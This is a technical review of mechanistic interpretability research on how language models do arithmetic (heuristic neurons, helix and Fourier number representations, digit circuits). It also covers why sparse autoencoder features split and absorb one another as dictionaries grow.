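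The transfer shows that these neurons carry the answer in a form the model can use in either format. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original mistake, because by these layers the model is already writing the answer, so copying the activations supplies the correct one more or less directly. The mistake may have occurred earlier, for instance in how the model processed the word problem.

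To check whether the neurons keep their types, the researchers ran the matching rule separately in each format. They grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" or "operand modulo", and compared the families that each neuron received. If a neuron is in "result range" and "result modulo" for symbols but only in "result range" for code, it doesn't count as an exact match, and its overlap is one family out of two, or 0.5. To estimate chance, they shuffled the labels among the neurons within each format. The figures for Llama-3-8B are:

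| Operation | Shared neurons | With a label | Same families in all three formats (chance) | Mean overlap between two formats (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% (5.2%) | 0.70 (0.32) |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% (0.9%) | 0.71 (0.41) |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% (2.4%) | 0.76 (0.57) |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% (2.1%) | 0.49 (0.18) |

The paper's main text gives higher overlaps for three of the operations, such as 0.83 for addition. The table uses the figures that the researchers compare with chance.

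Agreement is clearly better than chance for every operation, so the types do reflect something about the neurons that stays the same when the format changes. But the abstract's claim that shared neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families" is too strong. On average, only 30.6% of neurons keep exactly the same families, and in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, only 6.0% do for division. These percentages also seem to exclude unlabeled neurons, which make up about a quarter of the shared set for addition.

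Multiplication has the highest overlap, but also the highest overlap expected by chance. In all three models, every shared multiplication neuron got a label. We would expect this if nearly all of them matched "even result" for the reason given above, so the 0.76 for multiplication is less impressive than the 0.49 for division.

The exact-match figure could understate or overstate how similar neurons' behaviour is across formats. A neuron whose score moves from 0.61 to 0.59 loses a family although its behaviour has barely changed. A neuron that responded to multiples of 7 in symbols and multiples of 3 in code would stay in "result modulo". Comparing activation maps across formats would avoid both problems without requiring a list of types.

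*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that are used for both ordinary addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours. The paper sorts these neurons by numerical period instead of heuristic type.

### Changing one digit of the answer

If a group of neurons represents "the result ends in 7", activating it should make the model's answer end in 7. Du and colleagues tested this. The matching rule had left most of their neurons unlabelled, so they trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the 320 activations. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit.

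Changing a final 6 into a 7 meant setting the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and moving the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this method produced the intended ones digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. It produced the intended hundreds digit in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. Changing the ones digit also worked less well in Llama3.2-3B (49.4%) and Llama3-70B (42.3%). For subtraction in Llama3-8B, it succeeded in 61.4% of cases with 150 neurons.

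The answers change as expected from the labels, but the groups overlap. Ten separate groups of 50 neurons, one for each digit, would require 500 neurons, and the pool has only 320, so many neurons must belong to more than one group.

The success rates also depend on how far apart the digits are. Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked 98.6% of the time, but changing a 0 to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Pairs of digits that differ by 4 or 5 generally did worst, while 9 and 0 behaved like neighbours. This pattern would make sense if the neurons responded in a graded way to positions on a circle of ten digits, but there is no obvious reason for it if "ends in 0" and "ends in 4" are independent rules. Du and colleagues suspect a connection with the helix account of how models represent numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) offers another reading, based on a small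 preliminary analysis, in which some heuristic neurons are fragments of larger circuits that each handle one digit position.

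## Can the same arithmetic be grouped differently?

Other researchers divide the same calculation by its steps, by the digits of the answer, or by waves of different periods, rather than sorting neurons by heuristic type. These could be different descriptions of one mechanism or conflicting accounts of the network.

### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, using heat maps like those of Nikankin and colleagues. On these maps, a feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for the operands' last digits appears as a grid.

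Three paths lead to the answer, and one of them works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The other two paths, of low and moderate precision, combine the rough sizes of the operands into an estimate of about 92. The last digit and the estimate together determine the answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum leaves only 95.

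Instead of a list of types, the researchers place features on two axes. Going by the labels in the graph, one axis is the step of the calculation and the other is how precisely, and in what respect, the feature describes a number:

| Step | Last digit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Read an operand | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | About 30; about 59 |
| Combine the operands | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | Rough sizes of both |
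| Represent the sum | Ends in 5 | About 92 |

Heuristic types correspond roughly to the columns. The "ends in 9" and "ends in 5" features would both count as digit patterns, although the first helps activate the second.

The same steps apply to more than one prompt. The researchers also examined the weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections made sense and ran in the same order, from operands through lookup features to sums.

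### Why the sum needs a lookup step

The lookup step follows from how these features work. Each one adds up its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. If the operands a and b arrive separately, the total has the form f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c, where g and h can be any functions and c is a constant. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain g(1), g(2), h(3), h(4) and two copies of c. A general "sum = 5" feature would have to pass its threshold on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It would then also pass it on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It means that no feature can go directly from two separate operands to their sum.

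A lookup feature for 6 and 9 avoids the problem. It activates on 36 + 59 and 26 + 49, and swapping the second operands gives 36 + 49 and 26 + 59, whose operands still end in 6 and 9. A later feature can then collect all the digit pairs whose sums end in 5.

The constraint depends on the kind of unit. Neurons in GPT-J have the additive form, but neurons in Llama models multiply two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a function that preserves its sign. One such neuron could compute roughly (a + b − 4)(6 − a − b), which for whole numbers is positive only when a + b is 5. A transcoder trained on Llama would still have additive features, so a lookup step in its graph could come from the transcoder rather than the model.

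### Suppressing one digit

To test the graph, the researchers reversed each supernode's activations, as they had done with the acronym graph. Suppressing the last-digit features of either operand weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

The answers are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. It seems to have kept the tens digit and taken the ones digit from 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

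Both answers are in the nineties but have the wrong last digit, which is good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately. They provide little evidence about how the lookup step turns two digits into one. Reversing a feature is also different from removing it, so the later features may have received a combination of inputs that no real sum produces.

### Numbers as waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division in terms of waves. A Fourier transform rewrites a pattern over the numbers as a sum of waves with different periods. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 5, 15 and 25, so it carries information about the last digit. A wave with period 520 rises and falls once between 0 and 520, so it carries information about size.

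The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers up to 260, which it then answered with 99.7% accuracy. The logits it assigned to the possible answers contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with long waves. The researchers then removed either the long waves or the short ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10, and measured the accuracy that remained:

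| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the division into size and last digit. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. Haiku's answers of 98 and 91 were off by 3 and 4, so damaging the part that handles the last digit led to similarly small errors under two quite different methods.

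A network trained on addition doesn't necessarily use short waves. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, it showed no strong short waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was frequently off by one. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, for models trained from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether periodic structure appears. Grouping units by period could therefore work well in one network and fail in another that performs the same task.

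### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine waves with a straight line. They propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number a as

helix(a) = C·B(a),

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period places the number on a circle, and the line stretches a circle into a helix.

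On these circles, addition is rotation. Each unit turns a number through 360°/T, so the angles for 36 and 59 add up as follows:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

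The straight line then distinguishes 95 from 195. The circles with shorter periods help the model rule out sums that are close but wrong. Neighbouring sums are 180° apart on the circle with period 2 and 36° apart on the circle with period 10, but only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100. With perfect precision, the circle with period 100 would make the others unnecessary.

The model stores sines and cosines instead of angles, so it can't simply add the numbers in the table. It could use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect it does, but they could not isolate this step in the network.

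The researchers tested the helix by running GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first operand, inserting the helix's fitted representation of the right one, and measuring how much the correct answer's logit rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 rise produced by the model's own activations. Principal component analysis, a general-purpose compression method, raised it by 6.13 with nine dimensions, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no relevant effect, so the form is not flexible enough to fit every arrangement of the numbers.

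The helix did worse than the general-purpose compression on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. The evidence also covers only operands up to 99. In GPT-J, number representations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, so the same helix may not continue into larger numbers.

### Neurons as readers of the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark treat each neuron as taking its input from the helix, rather than assigning neurons to types. They describe that input as a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. The waves have the same four periods, each with its own strength and phase. Together, the lines and waves have 27 adjustable values per neuron.

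About 4,600 neurons, 1% of those in GPT-J, are enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts when the researchers fix the rest at their averages. Replacing these neurons' inputs with the fitted versions preserved roughly 75% of the performance with the real inputs. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 mostly read the operands, while later ones mostly read the sum and promote the answer. This two-stage sequence matches the order of the steps in the Haiku graph.

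A label such as "even result" could therefore describe how one neuron responds to a periodic code. A neuron that reads only the circle with period 2 would activate on every even result, and Nikankin and colleagues would give it that label. But a wave changes gradually, unlike an all-or-nothing rule. If a neuron follows a wave with period 10 that peaks at results ending in 5, the wave is still at 81% of its peak for results ending in 4 or 6. This fits the digit-changing experiment by Du and colleagues, in which 9 and 0 behaved like adjacent digits.

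*The Shape of Addition* (2026) disagrees with the clock-face picture and places 0 and 9 far apart, on a surface divided into layers by carries. Its evidence comes from two-dimensional plots and classifiers applied to the activations, and it does not locate the circuit that does the addition. Du and colleagues changed activations and observed the answers, which is better evidence about what the model uses.

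### Range neurons are harder to fit

Suppose a neuron responds only to results from 150 to 180. All the helix's periods divide 100, so changing the result by 100 leaves every wave unchanged and alters only the straight-line part of the neuron's input. If a GPT-J-style neuron is active at 165, it must also be active at 265 if the line rises, at 65 if it falls, or at both if it is flat. The helix therefore can't produce a single band in the middle of the range in one step. A Llama neuron could do it by multiplying two straight lines, as in (result − 150)(180 − result), but then the waves would play no part.

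The published labels don't show whether the bands repeat. Far fewer subtraction prompts have results from 250 to 280 (about 1,100) than from 150 to 180 (about 4,200). If a neuron responded most strongly to the higher band and next most strongly to the lower one, about 74% of its top 4,200 prompts would have results from 150 to 180. That is above the 60% threshold, so the neuron would get the range label.

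Ameisen and colleagues consider the helix account complementary to their own, but they found important features that it can't describe, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95. They suggest that these features account for some of the error in the helix fit. They also acknowledge that some of their less important, roughly periodic features could be artifacts of the periodic representation. Enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a finite list of numbers, so the periodic account is informative only if a few waves are enough.

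### Clusters by period

Feucht and colleagues come closest to testing whether neurons form periodic groups in a large model. They found a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream that carries the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 that write most strongly to it. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead kept these neurons and zeroed the rest of the layer's neurons, accuracy was 86%.

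The neurons fell into clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster's output directions also represented waves of the same period. Grouping neurons by when they activate and by their output directions therefore produced the same clusters, which is good evidence that the clusters reflect structure in the network. The structure is also fairly robust to a change of tool, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that most transcoder features relevant to addition in this layer correspond to neurons. Ablating 87 such features reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

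Most of these clusters can't act as a single number, because a position on a circle needs both a sine and a cosine. The exception is period 2, where the sine is zero for every whole number. One of the two neurons in this cluster responds to odd results and the other to even ones. Within the part of the residual stream that carries the sum, their output directions are almost identical (cosine similarity 0.997), but their effects are opposite because one neuron's activation is always negative. The pair very nearly meets the condition for a single causal variable. Ablating both neurons shifted probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

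Two results also suggest that something besides these clusters encodes a number's size. When the researchers copied the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model became more likely to answer 14, as expected, but also 114. These two numbers have the same position on every circle with a period of up to 100. When only the 28 neurons remained active in layer 18, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed neurons with longer periods, but non-periodic range neurons would explain the errors equally well.

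### Grouping by digit

Baeumel and colleagues group neurons by the digit of the answer they help produce. They took "347 + 231", whose answer is 578, and gave the neurons for the last digit the activations they have on "261 + 512", whose answer is 773. This should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the last digit, 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds digit.

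This grouping is largely compatible with the periodic one. A number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 depends only on its last digit, while its position on the circle with period 100 also depends on the tens digit. Representing the hundreds digit requires a longer period or a non-periodic part. But the groups differ greatly in size. On average, 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of the digit circuits, whereas the 28 neurons Feucht and colleagues found are 0.2% of the MLP neurons in their layer. Many of the neurons in the digit circuits may respond to a digit without contributing much to producing it.

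### Which experiment would separate the accounts?

A direct test would replace the activations of the same neurons with what each account predicts. Each neuron would follow a short sum of waves in one run and be on or off according to its heuristic label in another. Both versions should have the same number of adjustable values, and the test should use addition problems left out of the fitting, many with answers above 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark have replaced activations with wave predictions in GPT-J, using problems with answers below 200. Nikankin and colleagues ablated neurons according to their labels but did not replace activations with what the labels predict.

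The filtering experiment by Zhou and colleagues can't settle the matter, because a straight line or a single broad band consists mostly of long waves, so removing long waves also removes the non-periodic part. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) has a better design, which uses models trained on modular addition and subtraction. One intervention keeps only the average and five selected waves in the MLP activations, and the other removes just those five. The selected waves were both sufficient and necessary.

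Applying the same two interventions to the later layers of a pretrained model could show whether the size of the answer depends on waves. If the model could still add with only the base-10 periods, range neurons would probably be responding to slow waves. If the last digits stayed correct but the size was wrong, the model would also need a non-periodic part. Feucht and colleagues' interventions don't test this because they left the later MLPs intact, including layer 24, where Nikankin and colleagues found the neuron for results from 150 to 180.

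## Why do features split when the dictionary grows?

A network has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. When they train a larger dictionary on the same activations, broad features tend to split into several narrower ones. A family of these narrower features describes the network if they match distinctions the network makes, but if they are a by-product of how the dictionary was trained, grouping them only corrects for that training.

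### From base64 to chemical elements

Researchers at Anthropic described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). One of their examples was base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. A small dictionary had a single feature for base64 text. A larger one had three features, one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's "true features".

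*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reported on dictionaries of up to 33.5 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger dictionary had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these two findings. In the base64 example, the larger dictionary divided up something the smaller one already covered, while with the elements it seems to have added something the smaller one had left out. Only the base64 example is splitting, but the two cases could look much the same in a list of feature labels.

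### Why sparsity favours narrow features

An SAE's training penalises active features but not inactive ones, and this is enough to cause splitting. Suppose properties A and B are independent and each is present in half of all inputs, so the four cases are equally common. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B. Another has three features that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "both".

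| Input | Active features, two-feature dictionary | Active features, three-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.75 |

A dictionary with one feature for A and one for B reconstructs the activations perfectly. So does a dictionary with a third feature for "both", because the direction of that feature is the sum of the directions for A and B. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) show that adding the third feature reduces the average number of active features per input by the share of inputs in which A and B occur together. A sparsity penalty therefore favours splitting even when A and B are unrelated, as long as the dictionary has room for the third feature.

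The same saving is possible for larger sets of properties. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for each coloured shape. If it instead has nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active.

Features can split even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on points drawn from two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space. The clouds have no internal structure, so there are only two features to find. Yet over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

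### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Sparsity has a different effect when one property implies another. Suppose a general property, the parent, holds on 10% of tokens, and a more specific one, the child, holds on 2% and always implies the parent. With a separate feature for each, the average number of active features per token is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. Training can lower this by adding the parent's direction to the child's feature and keeping the parent's feature inactive whenever the child's is active. The parent's feature is then active on 8% of tokens, and the average falls to 0.10. The reconstruction is just as good, because the child's feature now supplies both directions.

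Absorption can also be partial. Shi and colleagues present a derivation in which a fraction δ of the parent's direction moves into the child's feature. When both properties are present, the parent's feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the child's feature supplies the rest. The average total activation is 0.12 − 0.02δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises towards full absorption.

In this formula, the child's direction can grow longer as it takes on more of the parent's. Some SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1, so the child's activation has to grow instead. Full absorption still helps in that case, because it lowers the average total activation from 0.12 to about 0.108. Shi and colleagues caution that the derivation compares solutions within only one family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs features.

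*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that training does reach such solutions. The researchers trained a four-feature SAE on data made from four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When direction 1 appeared only alongside direction 0, the SAE's feature for direction 0 stopped firing whenever direction 1 was present, and the feature for direction 1 came to represent the sum of the two directions. The other two features were unaffected.

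### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B by asking it for the first letter of a word, an answer that is easy to check. Each prompt included a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They searched published SAEs for the feature that best matched each letter. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the letter from the same activations.

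None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active features per token, the letter features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with many active features, they detected more of the right words but also fired on words that began with other letters.

One layer-3 feature appears to represent "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another feature, which responds to "short" however it is capitalized, fires instead. Its direction is only weakly similar to the "starts with S" probe's (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's). But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

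The researchers then ablated the features active on "short" one at a time and measured the gap between the correct letter's logit and the average logit of the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature reduced this gap by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared. This is good causal evidence that the feature had absorbed "starts with S", but only for one feature in one dictionary.

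Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues point out that these rates depend on three thresholds set by hand and have no estimate of false positives. The rates also cover only spelling, and the measure detects no absorption from layer 18 onwards because the model has by then moved the information about the letter to another token.

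Larger dictionaries have more room for specific features that can absorb general ones. In a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested training is meant to preserve general features.

Absorption makes grouping harder than ordinary splitting does. Chanin and colleagues also found an ordinary split, with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". An analyst can easily recognise and merge these. But to complete the "starts with S" group, the analyst would have to add the "short" feature, and neither its label nor its example texts suggest that it encodes a first letter. A method that groups features by their descriptions would probably miss it. Grouping by effects on the output could find it, but only on a prompt about spelling.

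### New information or the same information again?

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to separate features that add information from those that describe the same information more finely. They insert a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same layer. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the combined dictionary adds the same contribution twice.

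Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers compare the direction of each feature in the larger dictionary with all the directions in the smaller one. In GPT-2 Small, an older language model, a feature counts as new if its highest cosine similarity is below 0.7, and as a re-description otherwise. The researchers swap re-descriptions in groups, removing the related features from the smaller dictionary as they insert those from the larger one.

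The researchers moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288 by adding the new features and then swapping in the re-descriptions. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average. Adding new features increased the number of features active at once, while swapping in re-descriptions reduced it, as expected if re-descriptions mostly make the representation sparser.

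Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new, with no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these new features responds to the phrase "make sure". Both dictionaries had higher error on inputs that activate this feature than on other inputs, but the increase was 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger.

The boundary between new features and re-descriptions is partly a choice. Similarity varies continuously, and the researchers used a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma-2-2B after exploring the data. A feature just below the threshold counts as new, even though it may hardly differ from one just above it that counts as a re-description.

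The threshold at least allows for features with no counterpart. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead matched every feature in a larger dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one, however distant. They studied embeddings (lists of numbers that a model produces to summarise a text) of abstracts from astronomy and computer science papers.

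Some of the matches form sensible families. In astronomy, a general feature for periodicity appears in dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features. The largest dictionary also has narrower related features, such as one for nearly periodic changes in blazars, a type of bright galaxy. Other features don't split. A feature for O-type stars, which are hot and massive, is almost identical in all three dictionaries.

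One group of features has no shared meaning. The smaller dictionaries have a feature for luminous blue variables (LBVs), a type of star. In the largest dictionary, the features whose nearest neighbour is the LBV feature include one for Lyman break galaxies (LBGs) and one for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models of the universe. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the LBG and LTB features are new, and that the grouping may reflect the similar acronyms. An analyst who looked only at nearest neighbours would have recorded the LBV feature as splitting in three.

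They also checked whether splitting produces a consistent family tree. If it does, tracing a feature from the smallest dictionary to the largest should lead to the same descendants whether or not the path goes through the middle one. Some small groups, mostly of three features or fewer, matched perfectly. For the rest, the overlap generally ranged from 0 to 0.6. Leask and colleagues likewise found features in larger dictionaries that resemble several features in a smaller one, the way a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". These features have more than one parent, so a simple tree can't describe how they arose.

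### Taking a feature apart

If features in a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to separate them into their parts. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's features instead of on a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, about four of which were active for each direction.

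The results are often readable. A feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts that include science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the wrong options were random features, so the test doesn't show that the parts could distinguish Einstein from another German physicist.

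The parts account for only 55% of the variation among the 49,152 directions, so whatever is specific to Einstein may lie in the rest. Some parts are associations rather than components. For example, the feature for the Android operating system has a part for Californian cities. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs directions without testing activations or interventions, so it doesn't show that the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts.

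Leask and colleagues use these experiments to ask whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). Uniqueness also requires the same features to return when the dictionary is retrained from another seed. Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that many features in large ones are not atomic. Making a dictionary larger can therefore make it more complete but less atomic. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

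### Families of features that fire together

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for families within a single dictionary. Their method groups features that are active on the same abstracts:

1. For each pair of features, count how often they are active together and divide by how often one of them is active. If a feature is active on 100 abstracts and another is active on 30 of those, the link has a strength of 0.3.
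2. Drop links weaker than 0.1, then keep the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop.
3. Point each link from the more frequently active feature to the less frequent one. A feature with no incoming links is the parent of a family.
4. Remove the parents and repeat, to find smaller families inside the larger ones.

The method considers only features whose labels predict their activity well. Typical families have five to seven members. In astronomy, child features were active with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, which fits a parent that represents a general concept and children that represent separate special cases. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so those families look less like a hierarchy.

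Many features don't fit neatly into families. Only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family whose overall description predicted its activity well, and O'Neill and colleagues say the low-scoring families appear mostly spurious. When they used whole families to adjust a search for papers, turning a family down worked better than rewording the query, but turning one up did not. They suggest that strengthening a general concept may not require activating all of its special cases. If so, the features in a family can be related in meaning without working well as a single control.

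Absorption can make this method miss links between parent and child features. If a parent has lost all of a child's cases, the two are never active together, so their link has a strength of zero. For example, the word "short" could never link the "starts with S" and "short" features. The method therefore finds only families that absorption has left at least partly intact.

### When is a split worth its cost?

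Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging a dictionary by its description length instead of its sparsity. They imagine sending a network's activations to someone who already has the dictionary, and count the bits needed to specify which features are active and how strongly. A very sparse dictionary can have a long description length, because picking one feature out of a huge number takes many bits.

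An approximate upper limit for one token is

L × (b + log₂ D),

where L is the number of active features, b is the number of bits for each activation and D is the size of the dictionary. For a typical GPT-2 dictionary with 65 active features out of 25,000, and 7 bits per activation, this gives about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 original activations would take 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible 128-token text, so that only one would be active for each text. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this dictionary. The paper's figure of 13,993 comes from multiplying two terms that its formula adds. This dictionary still needs more bits than the typical one, but the difference is much smaller than in the paper.

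A feature that is either on or off, and is on with probability p, takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits to describe. In the example with A and B, the two features take 1 bit each, or 2 bits in total. The three exclusive features are each active a quarter of the time and take 0.81 bits each, or 2.43 in total. The two-feature dictionary therefore has the shorter description length, although the other is sparser.

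The result changes if A and B usually occur together. Suppose each is still present in half of all inputs, but 45% of inputs contain both. The two features still take 2 bits, while the three exclusive ones take only 1.57. Under this criterion, a combination should get its own feature when it is common enough.

The code needs the extra bits because it sends each feature separately, as if it were unrelated to the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose this kind of code so that people can understand each feature by itself. The criterion therefore favours statistically independent features, which helps a reader, but the network may not use the same units.

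Description length doesn't prevent absorption by itself either. In the earlier example, where the parent holds on 10% of tokens and the child on 2%, encoding them as separate features takes 0.610 bits, and absorption reduces this to 0.544. Separate features take fewer bits than absorption only if the code uses the hierarchy and mentions the child only when the parent is active. That takes 0.541 bits, less than 1% below absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues state that the hierarchical code is always shorter, but in this example the difference is too small to push training much toward it.

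They tested the criterion on dictionaries for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and compared dictionaries that had the same reconstruction error. The widest had features that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest had features for small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had features for pen strokes, which seem the most natural parts of a digit. They did not run this comparison on a language model, where it is much harder to say what the natural parts are.

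### Finer structure or an artefact?

The main support for the view that splits reflect real structure is evidence that larger dictionaries contain more information. This evidence comes from stitching and from experiments with networks trained on chess and the board game Othello, where researchers know the true state of the board. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries of 8,192 features recovered the board better than dictionaries of 4,096, although both scored similarly on the usual measures of quality. Some researchers also interpret individual splits as finer concepts, as Cunningham and colleagues did with several features for apostrophes in different contexts.

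This evidence does not show whether a particular split is real. A larger dictionary can recover more of the board and still divide some features needlessly. The examples with two properties and two clouds show that training can favour splits that match nothing in the data. Combinations such as "A only" and "both" are also easy to label, so neat labels are weak evidence of structure.

Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE in GPT-2 Small used at least ten features to represent the order of the names in prompts that mention two people, even though that order has only two possible values. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets barely overlapped. This looks more like memorising groups of prompts than learning finer concepts.

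The broad feature in a smaller dictionary may also be an artefact. Small dictionaries can merge correlated properties because they lack room for both, an error that Chanin and colleagues later called hedging. In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported similar mixtures in SAEs with too few active features, and concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too few. If a small dictionary has merged two properties, a larger one that separates them corrects the error.

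Even a dictionary of the right size may miss most of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of exactly 3,200 features. Two common designs explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions on the same kind of data. The features a dictionary finds can therefore depend heavily on the training method, even when its size is correct. The artificial directions had no correlations or hierarchy, so the result may not carry over to language models.

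The dispute is unresolved as of September 2026. Researchers have shown that training can produce splits and gaps without any matching structure, but nobody has measured what share of the splits in real dictionaries arise this way. Some may have another cause, such as several features dividing up a continuous quantity. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that Makelov's ten features have different causal roles and found none.

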